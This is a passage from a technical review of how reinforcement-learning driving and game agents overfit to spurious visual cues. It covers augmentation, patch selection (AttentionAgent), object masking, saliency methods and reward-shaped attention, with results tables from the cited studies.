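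The recorded outcome may be wrong for the altered sample, particularly if the copied number was the distance to a car. A second network therefore predicts the next state and the reward. It contains a learned table of which inputs affect which outputs, and a penalty on the number of links discourages unnecessary ones, such as one from brightness to collisions. The network should link collisions to car positions rather than to brightness, because the positions predict when a crash happens, while brightness predicts only whether other cars are around. If two inputs were identical in every sample, it would be impossible to tell from the data which one affected the outcome.

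Removing any part of the method lowered the test reward in Behavior, from 1.02 to 0.66 without the swapping, to 0.51 without the table of links, and to 0.41 without the predicting network. In the settings that Ding and colleagues tried, altering between 20% and 70% of the samples worked well, altering 1% gave no protection, and altering more than 80% harmed the agent in both training and test conditions. They acknowledge that a swap can break a true causal link as well as a spurious one.

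The method has a large advantage over a camera agent because its input already lists brightness and each car separately. Swapping the sidewalk between two images would first require finding its pixels and filling in what lies behind it. Ding and colleagues leave images to future work.

### Why random alterations help more with independent distractions

When the sky varies independently of the task, recolouring images gives the agent more of the variety that training already contains. This takes little compute, because one recorded frame can be recoloured many times without another simulator step. The correct action is the same for every copy, so the agent gets more evidence that colour does not matter, and the reward is consistent with that evidence.

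When a scene signal z always equals the vehicle signal x during training, the effect of an alteration depends on which signals it changes. In the braking example, training puts a weight of one half on each signal. If the test reverses the scene signal, so that z = −x, the two halves cancel and the car does not brake. Adding the same amount of independent noise to both signals during training does not help, because the weights shrink but remain equal, so they still cancel at test.

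Adding noise only to the scene signal solves the problem, because the vehicle signal is then the only reliable one, but weak noise works slowly. If the noise has 1% of the signal's variance, the error that depends on telling the two signals apart shrinks about 400 times as slowly as the error that both signals can reduce together. If the two variances are equal, it shrinks only about 7 times as slowly.

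The results of the robust methods that Ding and colleagues used for comparison fit this account. An agent trained with random Gaussian noise on its input earned 1.04 in Brightness during training but 0.55 at test, no better than the standard agent. In CarType it earned 0.53 at test, below the standard agent's 0.63.

Random changes of brightness could therefore work well in a camera version of the Brightness task, since they would break the link that misleads the agent. They would leave the link between a truck and its speed intact, and they would not help the left-turn agents, whose segmentation images contain no brightness. Shifting those images would move the sidewalk and the oncoming cars together, much like adding the same noise to both signals. Bertran and colleagues point out more generally that augmentation requires knowing beforehand which changes the agent should ignore.

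### Driving results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made agents more consistent when a scene's appearance changes. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained CARLA agents at clear noon and tested them in five other kinds of weather. Their method penalises an agent for choosing different actions for an image and an altered copy of it. It also trains the critic to give the same estimate when only the most salient pixels remain visible. Its average performance in CARLA was 69% better than that of earlier methods.

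They support the penalty with a proof that the drop in reward at test has an upper limit, which falls as the policy's actions in the two conditions become more alike. The proof does not establish which feature the policy should follow. An agent that brakes according to brightness acts inconsistently when the alteration changes brightness, but the penalty may not detect one that relies on the type of vehicle. The salient pixels come from the critic, so if the critic already relies on a misleading object, the loss may preserve that reliance.

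Two driving studies from 2026 show how much the choice of alteration matters, although neither used reinforcement learning for the relevant comparison. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) trained a driving model on blurred or dimmed images. This reduced the drop in its driving score by 1.31 points for the alterations used in training but by only 0.37 points for others, with no clear change on clean images.

*CLAP* (2026) deals with a correlation between place and weather that can arise unintentionally. The method adapts a driving model to difficult stretches of road using 5 to 20 frames of each, so the model may see a place only in sunshine. When the researchers changed difficult test scenes to rain or dusk, the error in the predicted path rose by 32%, from 1.43 to 1.88. After they used an image-editing model to add other weather and lighting to the training frames, the error in the changed scenes fell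 to 1.29. This editing separates the place from its weather, which random noise would not do. However, the test scenes were also edited images, so the gain in real rain could be smaller.

Designers can leave out inputs they know are irrelevant. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a control task in which the policy receives only the 4 relevant numbers out of 12, and noise replaces the other 8 at test. The policy cannot depend on numbers it doesn't receive, whatever the training data contain. The relevant parts of a camera image aren't labeled in advance, so designers have to decide which parts to remove.

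## Racing and game agents that see only part of the image

Some agents learn which parts of a camera image to keep, and others keep only the objects that a detector finds. Both designs remove the rest of the image from the policy's input, whereas gaze guidance keeps it and only discourages attention to it. Most of the evidence comes from games.

### How AttentionAgent chooses ten patches

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built AttentionAgent and trained it on CarRacing, a simple game with no traffic that shows a car from above on a randomly generated track. The agent earns 1,000 points for completing the track, divided equally among its tiles, and loses 0.1 points per time step. A car that covers the whole track in 900 steps scores 910. An agent solves the game if it averages more than 900 points over 100 drives.

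The agent shrinks each image to 96 × 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. From the colours in each patch it computes a key and a query of four numbers each. Comparing every patch with every other produces a table of attention weights, A, in which each row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues interpret a row as one patch's vote, divided among all the patches. The importance of patch j is the total it receives:

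vⱼ = A₁ⱼ + A₂ⱼ + … + A₅₂₉,ⱼ

With three patches, the invented votes might be as follows.

| Vote from | For road edge | For plain road | For grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Plain road | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

AttentionAgent selects ten patches of the image and gives its controller only the coordinates of their centres, 20 numbers in all. If it could select only one patch, it would choose the road edge. The controller is a small network with a memory of earlier frames that sets the steering, throttle and brake. It never receives the colours in a patch, so the coordinates are useful only if the agent selects patches consistently. For example, if the patches always lie on the edge of the road, their positions trace that edge.

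Gradient descent cannot easily train this selection. Suppose the tenth patch has 1.31 votes and the eleventh has 1.30. A small change in the weights that preserves the ranking doesn't change the action, so the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change swaps the two patches, and one pair of coordinates jumps.

Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm instead, which needs only the final scores. In each generation it draws 256 random variants of the agent, runs each one 16 times, and shifts the next generation towards the variants that scored best. The algorithm also uses a table with one row and one column per parameter to track how the parameters vary together. This table has about 13 million entries for AttentionAgent, which has only 3,667 parameters, but would have 22 trillion for a comparison agent with 4.7 million parameters.

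Evolution also needs a fast simulator. According to Pinto (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, the original training ran for 2,000 generations. That is about 8 million drives of up to 1,000 steps each. The reinforcement-learning agent in the first CARLA study trained for 10 million steps in total.

### Scores on altered tracks

After training, AttentionAgent mostly selected patches on the border of the road, and it shifted its selection to the bends before the car turned. Tang and colleagues then altered the game in three ways without retraining the agent. They made the road and grass randomly lighter or darker, put black bars at the sides of the screen, or placed a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car.

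The paper compares this agent with three others. The first has a separate controller and a world model that, like Dreamer's, learned to reconstruct the screen. The second has the same structure, but a genetic algorithm trained all of its parts together on the game score. The third learned with PPO from the full image. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 100 drives.

| Agent | Original | New colours | Side bars | Red blob |
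|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

AttentionAgent lost at most 48 points, while the side bars and the new colours each cost every other agent at least 184. The blob was a serious problem only for the world model. Tang and colleagues attribute the world model's sensitivity to details it keeps only for reconstructing the image.

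Each score covers 100 drives, so the large gaps cannot be explained by which tracks the agents happened to get. Random variation in training could contribute, because the scores appear to come from one trained agent of each kind. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the alterations suit attention-based agents, since the objects the agent needs to see stay the same.

### Alterations that defeated it

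When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane beside the real one, AttentionAgent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a cat video, the agent attended to the cat's white belly instead of the road. With random noise in place of the grass, its score fell to −58; a car that never moved would score about −100.

The selection mechanism explains how an agent could ignore a red blob but fail badly on noise. The controller receives only a small part of the image, but the voting stage receives all of it. In the original game, most of the background is plain grass, and the patches with the most votes contained details such as the red and white markers at bends. Selecting high-contrast patches would therefore have worked well in training, but a noisy background has high contrast everywhere. If the voting stage did learn to select patches by contrast, it had itself learned a spurious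 correlation.

An agent trained from scratch on the noisy background learned to drive, averaging 577 points with ten patches and 660 with twenty. It never selected the road. Tang and Ha explain in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) that it seemed to locate the lane by how many noise patches it had selected on either side. The noise was useful because it covered everything except the road.

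A year later, Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, tested AttentionAgent with the grass replaced by one of four still images and tried two remedies. One was a random filter that changes the textures in the agent's input image during training. The other was a new first layer that processes each patch separately, using the patch's recent changes and the car's last action, and ignores the order in which the patches arrive. AttentionAgent then selects patches using this layer's output instead of raw colours. The columns are named after the images.

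| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 | −81 | −57 | −107 | −56 |
| Random filter alone | 480 | 20 | 356 | 533 | −27 |
| AttentionAgent with random filter | 885 | −51 | 709 | 656 | 122 |
| AttentionAgent with new first layer | 801 | 646 | 503 | 661 | 171 |

The random filter recovered most of the score on two backgrounds and lowered the score only slightly on the original track. The new layer helped on all four backgrounds but lowered the original track's score by 100 points. Neither came close to solving the game on the fourth background. Both change what the selector receives, so their gains support the idea that the selector was the weak part.

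Pinto replaced the square patches with whole regions of similar colour and gave the agent only one region. This agent scored 910 on new tracks, compared with 889 for AttentionAgent after equally long training. It selected the smaller area of grass beside the road, which is usually on the side the car must turn towards. The grass was therefore a good cue, although a person might have labelled it background and removed it.

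In another game, the player has to dodge fireballs. Pinto's agent ignored them, watched the rightmost monster and kept moving from side to side. It did about as well as AttentionAgent because the monsters aim at the player's current position. Pinto also found that selection strategies were hard to change once established, because the controller adapts to the patches or regions it receives, so an early bad choice could persist even if a better one would eventually earn more reward.

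### Blanking everything except objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, fixed the selection in advance instead of learning it. Their method, OCCAM, uses a detector to draw a box around each moving object and blanks the rest of the frame. They tried four kinds of mask:

- Object masks keep the pixels inside each box.
- Binary masks fill every box with white.
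- Class masks fill each box with a shade that depends on the type of object.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate black-and-white image.

The PPO agents trained on 12 Atari games, with three seeds per design, and were then tested on altered versions of the games. The results are evidence about arcade games with fixed screens, not about driving. The object positions came from software made for these games, so the experiments hardly test what happens when a detector fails. The table shows scores before and after some of the alterations.

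| Alteration | Full image | Object mask | Binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid, new colours | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| Boxing, new player colours | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 |
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 |
| Riverraid, straight river | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 |

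The binary mask protected the agents almost completely against new colours because it contains no colour. The object mask, which keeps the objects' appearance, gave less protection in Boxing and Breakout and none in Freeway. Removing the background therefore helps only with cues in the background.

The last row is the best evidence against masking, because hiding a relevant feature made the agents overfit to the river they trained on. In Riverraid, the player flies a jet along a river whose banks are part of the background, so the masked agents could not see them. These agents still played the original game as well as the full-image agent, apparently because they had memorised the river's course. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river to a straight line, the masked agents lost nearly two thirds of their score, while the full-image agent lost 15%.

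The Pong results are harder to interpret. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the paddle instead. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still while the ball moved away from it. The full-image agent's score fell from 21 to −4, but the agent with object masks still scored 20. The masked agent could still see the misleading cue, because the paddle is an object. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masking encourages the network to use the ball, which is the object that touches its own paddle. However, a full-image agent that used another algorithm, C51, scored 18, so the choice of algorithm may matter as much as masking.

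Freeway is more like the left turn, since the player has to cross a road between moving cars. Blüml and colleagues made crossing trivial by stopping all the cars at the edge of the screen, but the full-image agent's score fell from 32 to 7, and the agents with object and binary masks scored 0. These two agents had not learned when it was safe to cross, even though they saw almost nothing but the traffic and the player.

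### Softer masks

Some methods reduce the influence of the background without removing it completely. In *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023), a small network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, dimming those with low multipliers before the actor and critic receive the image. The network learns from the critic's ordinary training loss, so it needs no labels. Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues tested it on a robot arm and on simulated robots in front of unfamiliar videos.

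In the simulated tasks, adding the mask to an agent trained on unaltered images raised the average reward only from 175 to 183. When training also blended each image with a random photograph, the mask raised the reward from 481 to 664. The difference makes sense because dimming the background reduces the critic's errors when random photographs make it unreliable, but doesn't help when the background never changes. Even so, *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* describes the generalisation of this masking network as "rather weak".

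The second method, SGQN, uses the agent's own saliency maps. In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) trained the critic to rely on the most salient pixels, with a consistency loss like the one Sun and colleagues later used in CARLA. The network also learns to predict, from an altered copy of the image, which pixels are most salient. On five simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar videos in the background, SGQN's average reward was 748, compared with 468 for the next-best method.

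Bertoin and colleagues assume that the first saliency maps are reasonably good. But *A Simple Framework for Generalization in Visual RL under Dynamic Scene Perturbations*, by Song, Choi and colleagues, shows a simulated running robot whose critic's saliency map highlights the ground more than the robot, even after training on altered images.

### What a mask would do to a left turn

Blanking only the sidewalk would leave its outline visible, so a left-turn agent could time its turn by the blank area just as well. To hide the kerb's position, the mask would have to remove the road surface too, since the sidewalk begins where the road ends.

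If Zhuang and colleagues' agents were trained from the start with a mask that leaves only the vehicles visible, any remaining drop in performance between Town 1 and Town 5 could not come from the sidewalk or the sky. But the mask would also hide the width of the junction. An agent could memorise how long the crossing takes in Town 1, much as the masked Riverraid agents apparently memorised the river, and then accept gaps in traffic that are too short at a wider junction.

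The agent would also lose much of its information about its own speed, which it has to infer from how the scenery moves between frames. With only the other car visible, waiting while a car approaches at 5 metres per second could look almost the same as creeping forward at 2 metres per second towards a car travelling at 3, because the distance shrinks at the same rate. However, the moving agent needs less time to clear the junction. Giving the agent its speed as a separate number would solve this problem, but the width of the road would still be hidden. Restoring the road surface to the image would show the width, but it would also restore the outline of the sidewalk.

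A car that also steers needs lane markings and road edges at every moment. An object mask removes features like the road edges that AttentionAgent selected on the track. A designer could give the full road image to a steering network and a masked image to a second network that decides when to go, but the second network would still need information about the junction's width.

Detection errors are more dangerous with a mask than without one. If a detector misses a pedestrian for half a second, a car moving at 8 metres per second covers 4 metres without the person in its input. A policy that receives the whole image might still react to the pedestrian's pixels, even if attention guidance has given them little weight. Blüml and colleagues warn that misidentified or omitted objects could bias an agent, and that masking could cause unexpected failures if it removes critical information. A mask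 based on imperfect labels, such as SegFormer's, could remove a misclassified car.

Using reward to learn which patches to select avoids the need for a detector, but it again lets the agent overfit to non-vehicle objects. If the sidewalk's position correlates with safe gaps in the training town, the agent can learn to select sidewalk patches, just as an ordinary policy can learn to use them. AttentionAgent may have learned a similar correlation on the track. It mostly selected patches on the left side of the road, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car always driving counterclockwise around a closed loop. They do not report a test on a clockwise track.

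The fixed number of patches is another risk in traffic. On AttentionAgent's grid, a car that appears 21 by 21 pixels can contain up to 16 complete patches. A single nearby vehicle could therefore account for all ten selected patches, and the controller would receive no information about a pedestrian or a second car behind it.

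## Reward terms that change what the agent attends to

Masks and patch selection limit what a policy can use, while a different reward leaves the input unchanged but alters which parts of it are useful. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three driving agents with the same network design and training recordings but different rewards. One agent gave almost five times as much attention to its planned route as another, yet all three drove without failure about equally often. This is evidence against the idea that an agent's attention explains how well it drives, although nobody has yet compared the three in unfamiliar surroundings.

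### Three rewards for the same network

The agents learned in V-Max (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), a framework that replays real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. After one second of replay, the agent takes over steering and acceleration for up to 80 steps of 0.1 seconds. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does.

The three rewards at each step are:

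basic = −C − O − L

minimal = basic − 0.2D + 0.2P

complete = minimal + 0.2K − 0.1S − 0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

At each step, C is 1 if there is a collision, O if the agent leaves the road, L if it runs a red light, D if it leaves the planned route, P if it makes progress, K if it drives comfortably and S if it speeds. Each is 0 otherwise. TTC is the time to collision in seconds.

Suppose a car makes comfortable progress on its route, within the speed limit, but is 0.75 seconds from a collision. The last term, for time to collision, subtracts 0.1, so the complete reward is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. This penalty can never exceed the bonus for progress, but it applies before a crash. Under the other two rewards, the agent learns about other cars only from collisions.

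The complete reward adds three terms at once, so the time-to-collision penalty may not be what changed the agent's attention. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also trained only the complete agent and got the other two from Charraut and colleagues, whose paper lists the penalty for leaving the route as 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the minimal agent was trained with 0.6, its greater attention to the route could come from the larger penalty.

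### A driving scene as a list

The network receives no image. Its input is a list of 280 tokens, each a short set of numbers that describes one thing:

- 200 points on the road
- 40 tokens for other road users (the eight nearest, at five moments each)
- 25 for traffic lights (the five nearest, at five moments each)
- 10 points along the planned route, five metres apart
- 5 for the car itself, one per moment

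An agent with this input can't time its driving by the sky or the texture of a building. But in the standard V-Max setup, the road points mark the road's boundaries up to 70 metres ahead, so an agent could still use the outline of the kerb to time a left turn, much as it could in a segmentation image. Removing the boundaries would be a poor solution, since these agents also steer.

A list can also contain misleading cues that no camera would pick up. Charraut and colleagues point out that route points can give such a cue if they follow the human driver's recorded path. When the driver stopped in a junction to let others pass, the path ends there, and an agent can learn to stop at the end of the path without watching the traffic. They replaced these paths with routes that continue along the lane.

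In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) found similar shortcuts in a behaviour-cloned model that receives objects and a simple drawn map. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the model still planned a path around it. When they removed the cones behind the warning sign but left the sign in place, the model did not react at all. It had learned a fixed response to cones because the training scenes contained so few kinds of obstacle.

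The model also depended on its training towns. Its driving score on routes in CARLA's Town 13 fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when Gerstenecker and colleagues left that town out of training. Town 13 had supplied almost 40% of the data, and they replaced it by repeating the rest, so part of the drop may be due to less varied data.

### How the reward changed attention

These agents apply attention to the list entries, so a token's weight corresponds to a particular object more directly than in a network whose earlier layers have mixed neighbouring pixels. Benabdelouahad and colleagues added up the weights in the first attention layer for each category. The table compares each category's share, in percent, with the share it would have if the weight were spread evenly over all 280 tokens. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

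| Input | Even spread | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road points | 71.4 | 63.2 | 42.7 | 52.1 |
| Other road users | 14.3 | – | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Route points | 3.6 | 7.1 | 33.5 | 16.4 |
| Traffic lights and own car | 10.7 | – | 19.6 | 25.9 |

The minimal agent, which earns reward for following the route, gave the route points over nine times the attention they would get if attention were spread evenly. The complete agent gave them about 4.6 times their even share, and the basic agent gave them twice their even share, although its reward has no term for the route. The route may still help the basic agent stay on the road.

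Both agents with a reported figure gave other road users much less than an even share of attention, partly because a scene with fewer than eight road users nearby leaves some of the 40 tokens empty. The choice of baseline also matters, because the complete agent gave road users a third more attention than the minimal agent did, but still only about two fifths of an even share.

The basic agent's figures come from just three scenes, and it crashed in two of them. The other two agents drove in 50 scenes. The attention analysis also used only one trained network for each reward. All three networks started from the same random seed, which removes one difference between them but doesn't show how much the shares would change with another seed. The gap between 33.5% and 16.4% is large, and the reward is a plausible cause. Without more seeds, it's hard to say how much of the smaller gap, between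 5.6% and 4.2%, comes from the reward.

### Attention when a collision is close

Benabdelouahad and colleagues expressed danger as a risk score:

risk = 1 − TTC/3, limited to values between 0 and 1

Risk counts as low below 0.2, when a collision is more than 2.4 seconds away, and high above 0.7, when it is less than 0.9 seconds away. From low to high risk, the complete agent's attention to other road users rose from 3.9% to 6.8%, an increase of 77% before rounding. The minimal agent, which has no time-to-collision penalty, increased its attention from 2.5% to 4.6%, or by 89% before rounding, so it reacted at least as strongly in relative terms.

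These figures come from 16 scenes that the researchers selected because attention and risk rose together (a correlation above 0.3), so some increase was certain. Even at high risk, road users received less than half the attention they would have received if it had been spread evenly.

The researchers also argue that the time-to-collision penalty creates a "vigilance prior", a habit of watching other road users even when there is no threat. In 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving to compare, the complete agent paid more attention to road users than the minimal agent, by 151% on average. This average excludes the other ten scenes, where the gap was absent or reversed. If each agent were equally likely to come out ahead in a scene, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

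The two agents also drive differently, so they soon face different situations in the same scene. At the first step after the replay, however, both agents receive identical input. The gap was already present at that step in the scenes where the complete agent led. Comparing the first step in all 50 scenes would be a fairer test.

Danger made the complete agent spread its attention slightly more evenly across the five categories, raising the entropy from 1.77 to 1.80 bits. Attention shifted from the road, the largest category, towards a small one. Concentrated attention is therefore not a reliable sign that an agent is attending to traffic.

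### Why pooling hides the link with risk

Benabdelouahad and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.088 between risk and attention to road users when they combined all 3,676 time steps of the complete agent's drives. The correlations within individual drives averaged 0.291.

Two invented drives show how this can happen. In the first, risk takes the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and attention to road users is 7%, 8% and 9%. In the second, risk is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and attention is 2%, 3% and 4%. Attention rises with risk in each drive, so both rank correlations are 1. But the second drive has slightly higher risk and much lower attention, perhaps because fewer road users are nearby. Pooling all six steps lowers the correlation to 0.2.

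To average correlations, the researchers first converted each one, ρ, with Fisher's transform:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

They averaged the z values and converted the result back. This gives strong correlations more weight. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 average to about 0.66 instead of 0.5.

The difference between 0.088 and 0.291 is due partly to pooling and partly to which scenes were included. The 0.291 figure covers only the 31 scenes in which risk varied substantially, while the 0.088 figure also includes 19 scenes with little variation in risk for attention to follow. A pooled correlation for the same 31 scenes would isolate the effect of pooling.

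The 95% interval for the within-drive average runs from 0.125 to 0.442, so a positive link is well supported for this one agent. The number of nearby road users does not explain the link, since controlling for it lowered a related correlation only from 0.262 to 0.247. The researchers also report that 81% of the individual correlations were statistically significant, but this is less convincing because steps a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and so are not independent observations.

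A strong correlation between attention and risk doesn't guarantee safe driving. In the one scene with published correlations for all three agents, the basic agent had the highest, 0.99 compared with 0.77 for each of the others, but it was also the only agent whose drive ended early.

### Different attention, similar accuracy

Accuracy here is the percentage of drives in which the agent did not collide, leave the road or run a red light. Averaged over three seeds, it was 96.7% with the basic reward, 97.3% with the minimal reward and 97.4% with the complete reward. These differences are no larger than the variation between seeds.

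The three agents attend very differently but perform similarly, which suggests that unusual attention does not reliably cause bad driving. An attention map is therefore a poor basis for predicting failure, at least on recordings like those used in training. Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that reward shapes how attention is distributed. They do not use attention to predict failure, and they set aside the dispute over whether it explains decisions.

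The result is weaker evidence against the attention account of overfitting than it first appears, because accuracy has little room to vary and ignores how far the car gets. The human drivers' own recorded paths scored 98.1% by the same rules, because errors in the data count as failures. In Charraut and colleagues' experiments, agents with the basic reward covered 79% of the human driver's distance, while agents with the route-following reward covered 165%. The two groups differed in their attention to the route and in their behaviour, but both avoided failure.

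In the 50 scenes of the attention study, the complete agent crashed or left the road in eight and the minimal agent in none, even though the complete agent gave road users more attention. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008). With 97.4% accuracy, the complete agent should fail in only one or two scenes out of 50, so these scenes may have been unusually hard for it.

The linear controller also gives reason to expect equal accuracy on familiar data. In the left turn, gaze guidance likewise helped only in the unseen town, and the three reward agents have not been tested in an unseen town.

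### Rewards that helped on new tracks

A change of reward can improve generalisation without any change in attention. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, studied a racing simulator in which the agent receives 29 sensor readings instead of an image. The reward at each step is

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

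where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. For a car that points straight along the track, this simplifies to V(β − |d|). With β = 1, driving faster pays even when the car is at d = 0.6. With β = 0.5, speed costs it reward there, so the agent has a reason to slow down whenever it can't stay near the centre.

In earlier experiments with β = 1, all three trained agents crashed on every unseen track. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new agents with β = 0.5. On the easier training track, 13 of 30 learned to complete laps, and of those 13, 10 finished one unseen track and 9 finished the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to complete laps, but all four finished both unseen tracks.

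The cautious agents took 77 seconds to lap the easier training track, compared with 54 for the original agents. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lower speed, which leaves more room for error in sharp bends. The success rates count only agents that had learned the training track, and more than half had not, so the cautious reward did not make training reliable.

The same explanation could apply to the left turn if the unguided agents failed there because they accelerated too early. A reward that discouraged early acceleration might reduce their drop in performance in a new town, even if they still attended to the sidewalk and the spurious correlation remained.

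### More reward terms and unfamiliar drivers

Adding reward terms does not necessarily help. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained agents by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the cars. The agents received lists of up to 31 nearby road users and 128 road segments. One reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. Another added terms for comfort and staying aligned with the lane.

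Agents trained with the simple reward almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves. Among cars that followed standard rules for keeping their lane and distance, the collision rate was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps. The gap was larger with the more complex reward.

These agents had overfitted to how other vehicles behave, which is a different problem from relying on the sidewalk. If every car in training yielded or accelerated in the same way, an agent can attend to the right car and still misjudge it, and an attention map would not reveal the error.

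Distelzweig and colleagues point to reward conditioning as one solution. At the start of each episode, every car gets random weights for its reward terms, and these weights are part of its input. A single network then learns to drive aggressively under some weights and cautiously under others, which improves generalisation by making the other drivers in training more varied. The best-known system of this kind needed 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, and designers still have to choose the range of weights.

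### A test in unfamiliar surroundings

Benabdelouahad and colleagues drew all their scenes from the Waymo recordings, but V-Max can also run nuPlan, a dataset recorded in other places. Charraut and colleagues tested agents on both datasets using the route-following reward. Agents trained on Waymo scored 97.3% on Waymo and 87.7% on nuPlan, while agents trained on nuPlan scored 95.3% on nuPlan. Most of the drop therefore comes from unfamiliarity with nuPlan rather than from nuPlan being harder.

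However, the agents collided about as often on nuPlan (1.9% of drives) as on Waymo (1.8%), and they left the road in 2.7% of drives, compared with 0.8% on Waymo. If each failed drive is counted only once, the agents must have committed red-light violations in nearly 8% of drives on nuPlan, up from about 0.2% on Waymo. The two datasets may represent traffic lights differently. A drop of this kind is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent has neglected other vehicles.

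A useful comparison would train at least five agents for each of the three rewards, with the same penalty for leaving the route, and test them all on both datasets. It should count each kind of failure separately and also measure progress, as *DriveVLM-RL* does by recording how much of each route a car completes. In two unseen towns, the *DriveVLM-RL* agent completed more of the route than the other agents tested, but only 38% in Town 3 and 30% in Town 5.

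If the three rewards led to equal drops, the differences in attention would matter little for generalisation. If the drops differed, the cause could be attention, but it could also be speed, as on the racing tracks. Separating the two would require changing the input directly, and the route points are a good input to change because the agents differ most in their attention to them. An experimenter could shift the points two metres sideways, without changing the road or traffic, and record how much each agent's steering changed. If attention reflects reliance, the minimal agent should react most and the basic agent least.

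In a related test, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, studied models that predict a car's path from Waymo data. Human labellers marked every road user that could have influenced the driver, on average only 13% of those present, and the researchers deleted the rest. The correct prediction stayed the same, but the models' errors changed by an average of 25% to 38% of their original size. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. High attention to road users can therefore include attention to many that don't matter.

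The same deletions would work on the three driving agents. Deleting from a list is cleaner than deleting from an image, because marking an entry as absent leaves no blank patch for the network to react to. To test whether an agent relies on the kerb, an experimenter could select left turns across traffic and move only the boundary points beyond the car's path. If the agent then pulled out at a different moment, with every vehicle where it was before, it would be using the edge of the road to judge the gap.
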